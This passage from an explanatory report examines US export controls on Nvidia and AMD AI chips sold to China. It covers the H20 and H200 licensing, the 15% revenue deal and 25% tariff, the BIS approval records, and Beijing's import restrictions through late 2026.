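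| Nvidia, to October 2022 | $702 million inventory charge, cause partly unclear | 11.8% |
| Nvidia, to April 2025 | $4.5 billion H20 charge | 10.3% |
| Nvidia, to April 2025 | $2.5 billion of H20s not shipped | 5.7% |
| Nvidia, to July 2025 | $8.0 billion of H20 sales lost, as forecast | 17.1% |
| AMD, to June 2025 | $800 million MI308 charge | 10.4% |

AMD has no row for 2022 because it expected no material impact. The 2025 charges took almost the same share of a quarter's revenue at both companies. Lost revenue is the better comparison across the years. For Nvidia, it was about 3% at most in 2022 and, by the company's estimate, 17% in the first full quarter after the H20 letter. The inventory charges alone would make 2022 look slightly worse, because much of that year's charge probably had nothing to do with the letter.

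### Company losses and China's computing power

Nvidia's losses are a poor measure of what China went without, partly because Chinese companies had already bought a large supply of H20s when the letter arrived. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of them in the under eleven weeks before the requirement. That was nearly twice the average rate for 2024, when analysts estimated H20 shipments to China at $12 billion, according to Lim. Some buyers may have been stocking up in case of new controls, but Nellis and Freifeld also reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were ordering more because of demand for DeepSeek's low-cost models.

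The write-down is an even worse guide to how much computing power China lost, because it includes chips that Nvidia had only committed to buy and values them at cost rather than at the price a customer would pay. Nvidia did not disclose how many H20s the charge covered. A Chinese company that missed a delivery might have bought Huawei chips, rented computing power abroad or trained a smaller model. Nvidia's loss would have been the same in each case, even though China would have lost a different amount of computing power.

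## Licenses, payments and shipments after the letters

When Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, some coverage described the April 2025 control as reversed. That word can mean that BIS grants licenses while a letter stays in force, withdraws the letter so that the company no longer needs a license, or keeps the license requirement but relaxes its review policy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) granted licenses for the H20 and the MI308. It does not seem to have withdrawn either letter, though it did withdraw its letters on chip-design software in July 2025. In January 2026, BIS published a change to its review policy, mainly for the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip. That rule does not mention the April 2025 letters, and it changes how BIS judges applications, not who has to apply. The April 2025 requirement therefore appears to have still been in force in early December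 2026. Because the letters are unpublished, it is unclear whether BIS also rewrote the review policy in them or approved applications under the original one.

### The 15% arrangement

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20. AMD said that the Commerce Department would move its MI308 applications forward for review. Neither company could ship on those assurances alone. BIS began issuing H20 licenses in early August, shortly after Huang met President Trump. Within days the Financial Times reported that both companies had agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. Trump confirmed the arrangement and said he had first asked for 20%.

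Lawyers quickly cited the Constitution, which forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court applies that clause strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the charge was a percentage of the cargo's value and did not match the port services exporters used. A payment of 15% of revenue has the same weakness, since it rises with the price of the chips rather than the cost of processing a license. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids the government from charging a fee in connection with a license application.

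The administration's defense of the arrangement was weak. The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics. Trump called the H20 obsolete, and Bessent suggested the arrangement could be a model for other industries. The government could also have argued that the companies had agreed to pay, or that a chip made in Taiwan and shipped straight to China is not exported from an American state. The Taiwan argument seems stronger, because a company's consent means little when the government can refuse it a license. But it does not overcome the ban on license fees, which applies wherever the goods come from.

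No court seems to have ruled on the arrangement. The companies with the clearest standing to sue were the ones that wanted the licenses.

The amounts turned out to be small. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that officials expected 15% or more of the sales revenue, but that the government had not published a regulation requiring it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October, and 15% of that is $7.5 million. AMD sold about $390 million of MI308s to China in the last quarter of 2025, and 15% of that is $58.5 million. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in December that the company was ready to pay. Neither company appears to have published what it paid, so the $66 million total is what the government was due on those sales, which may differ from what it received.

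### Beijing's resistance to the H20

Chinese officials had begun to discourage purchases before the first licenses arrived. On July 31, 2025, the country's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any. In August, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had urged companies to avoid the chip, especially for government work.

Nvidia's H20 sales of $50 million were 1% of what Kress had thought possible in a good quarter. She blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China, but the sales figure doesn't show how much each contributed. AMD's much larger sales a few months later suggest that Beijing discouraged purchases unevenly, or that it was targeting Nvidia in particular.

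### The H200 and the 25% payment

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026), the decision followed intense lobbying by Huang, and Nvidia agreed in return to give the government 25% of the proceeds. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP of about 15,800 is 6.7 times the H20's. Its memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second is also higher than the H20's, and bandwidth was one of the measures BIS had used to restrict the H20 eight months earlier.

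The H200 already needed a license under the published chip rules, not under a letter, and applications faced a presumption of denial. The January 2026 rule replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, so BIS probably chose the limits with that chip in mind.

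To qualify for case-by-case review, the applicant must also certify several things:

- Exports will not delay any American customer's order, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The total processing power of that chip model exported to China will be no more than half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States for use there.
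- The buyer will screen its own remote users, and the applicant will give BIS a list of those in China and seven other countries.
- An independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States before export.

Even if BIS extended the new policy to chips that it controls by letter, the volume cap would allow almost no H20 exports, because the cap is half of US sales and Nvidia sold few, if any, H20s in the United States. The H20 would therefore have a harder time qualifying than a chip with nearly seven times its processing power.

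The more lenient review also applies only to exports from the United States, and shipments to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China, and the government collects its 25% as a tariff on that import, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

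The tariff is legally much safer than the 15% arrangement because the Constitution allows import duties. Trump imposed it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. A challenger could still argue that a tariff on chips imported only to be re-exported is in effect an export tax. Unlike a share of revenue, the tariff is due from the importer when the chips arrive in the United States, whether or not China later lets them in.

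Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. A 25% tariff on that amount would be $600 million, but the tariff is based on the value declared at customs, which may be lower than the sale price.

### What BIS approved

BIS normally keeps license applications confidential. On November 19, 2026, Representative Brian Mast used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish records of the applications for China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the act's history.

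By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million chips that Nvidia and AMD had requested across 21 applications, according to *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200s and AMD's MI325Xs. The approved share was about 26%, though the rest may include requests BIS had not yet decided as well as ones it had refused or cut.

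The volume cap could explain part of the gap. To export 3.4 million chips under the cap, the two companies would have needed to ship about 6.8 million of the same models to American customers. Exporting the 879,868 approved chips would have required about 1.8 million domestic shipments. But the cap did not cover every approval, because the records begin in December 2025, before the rule existed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

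The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Defense Department lists all four as companies with ties to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. The department added some approved buyers to that list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Being listed does not by itself block an export, but the January rule requires the applicant to confirm that no military user will receive the chips or have remote access to them. Still, the government restricted the A100 in August 2022 because it might reach military users, and the H200 has about three times the A100's processing power.

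The speed of the approvals is in dispute. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, had pressed staff in recent months to hurry H200 licenses, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Stanciuc recounts that two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections. Responding to the House records the next day, a BIS spokesperson said that the agency had a "long track record of transparency with Congress" and that the January rule had added significant security requirements. The statement did not address the account of Kessler's conduct.

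Nvidia said that licensing had taken more than half a year, with strict conditions and limited volumes. Both accounts could be accurate, since an official can rush the end of a slow process. The House records do little to settle this because they stop in May, and The Information was describing the months before November. The total number of approved chips may also have risen well above 879,868 since May.

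### How many chips arrived

According to EconoTimes, the records mark the entries "Approved, not shipped," and for some time that was largely accurate. Kessler told the committee on July 14, 2026, seven months after Trump's announcement, that very few H200s and equivalent chips had shipped. He called the quantity "trivial," according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

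Shipments had increased by August, and ByteDance and Tencent had taken deliveries. But most licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland, two people told Reuters in a story published by AsiaOne as *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The same story cites a July report in The Information that Beijing might allow fewer than 200,000 in total, for training AI models, and wanted companies to prefer Chinese chips for inference.

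The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter to October had paid for all of those chips, each would have cost $4,000. At an assumed price of $25,000, the same revenue covers only 96,000 chips. Earlier sales cannot explain the gap if Kessler was right that exports were trivial in mid-July. Nvidia may have shipped chips for which it had not yet recorded the revenue, or the stockpile may include chips from other channels. The two sources may also have been wrong about the number.

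On November 17 Kress said that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. A spokesperson added that shipments had stopped despite the approvals. Beijing's import limits are one plausible cause. Washington had also grown more hostile that month, after Huang stepped down amid allegations about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. The US was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had diverted Nvidia chips to China.

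Two days earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued an interim rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by renting advanced chips in other countries' data centers (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Bessent then said sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restriction. Huang had returned as chief executive by the time he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, but Nvidia does not seem to have announced that H200 shipments would resume.

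The halt cost Nvidia little. The $2.4 billion was about 2% of its revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, as Nvidia reported it.

### Do the restrictions help Chinese chipmakers?

Huang argues that American restrictions give Huawei a protected home market, where it can grow until it competes with Nvidia elsewhere. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang argues more generally that the United States does best when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology.

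The H200 episode counts against the simple version of Huang's argument. After Washington partly opened the market, Beijing kept it mostly closed, protecting its own chipmakers by turning away 600,000 chips that Chinese companies wanted. Huang could reply that Beijing learned to distrust American supply because of the restrictions of 2022 to 2025. That may well be true, but if so, further licenses will not easily restore its trust.

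Prices in China's unofficial market suggest that domestic chips are not yet an adequate substitute. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Huawei could supply comparable hardware in large quantities. This supports the case for restriction, at least in the short run.

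Nvidia has not lost the Chinese market altogether. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the controls, with a total list price of over $35 billion. These figures are for orders, not deliveries, and Beijing could block them too. If the orders go through, Nvidia will have kept a large business in China while the United States withheld Nvidia's best chips, which is roughly what supporters of the controls hoped for.

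One year of shipments is too short to test Huang's long-term prediction. Huawei could still use a few years of guaranteed demand to catch up.

### From approval to use

An approval sets the maximum number of chips a company may ship, and the company may ship fewer or none. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Beijing controls what crosses from there to the mainland. US records therefore count an H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse as an export to China, even though mainland records don't yet count it as an import.

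Official information is even scarcer once a chip reaches its buyer. The laboratory test confirms the chip's specifications before the chip leaves the United States. After that, BIS depends largely on what the applicant and the buyer tell it about security and remote users. The published totals do not show whether a company used its chips to train a model, rented them out or left them in storage. Three people cited by AsiaOne said small numbers of H200s also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, and a license may not name the company that ended up with them.
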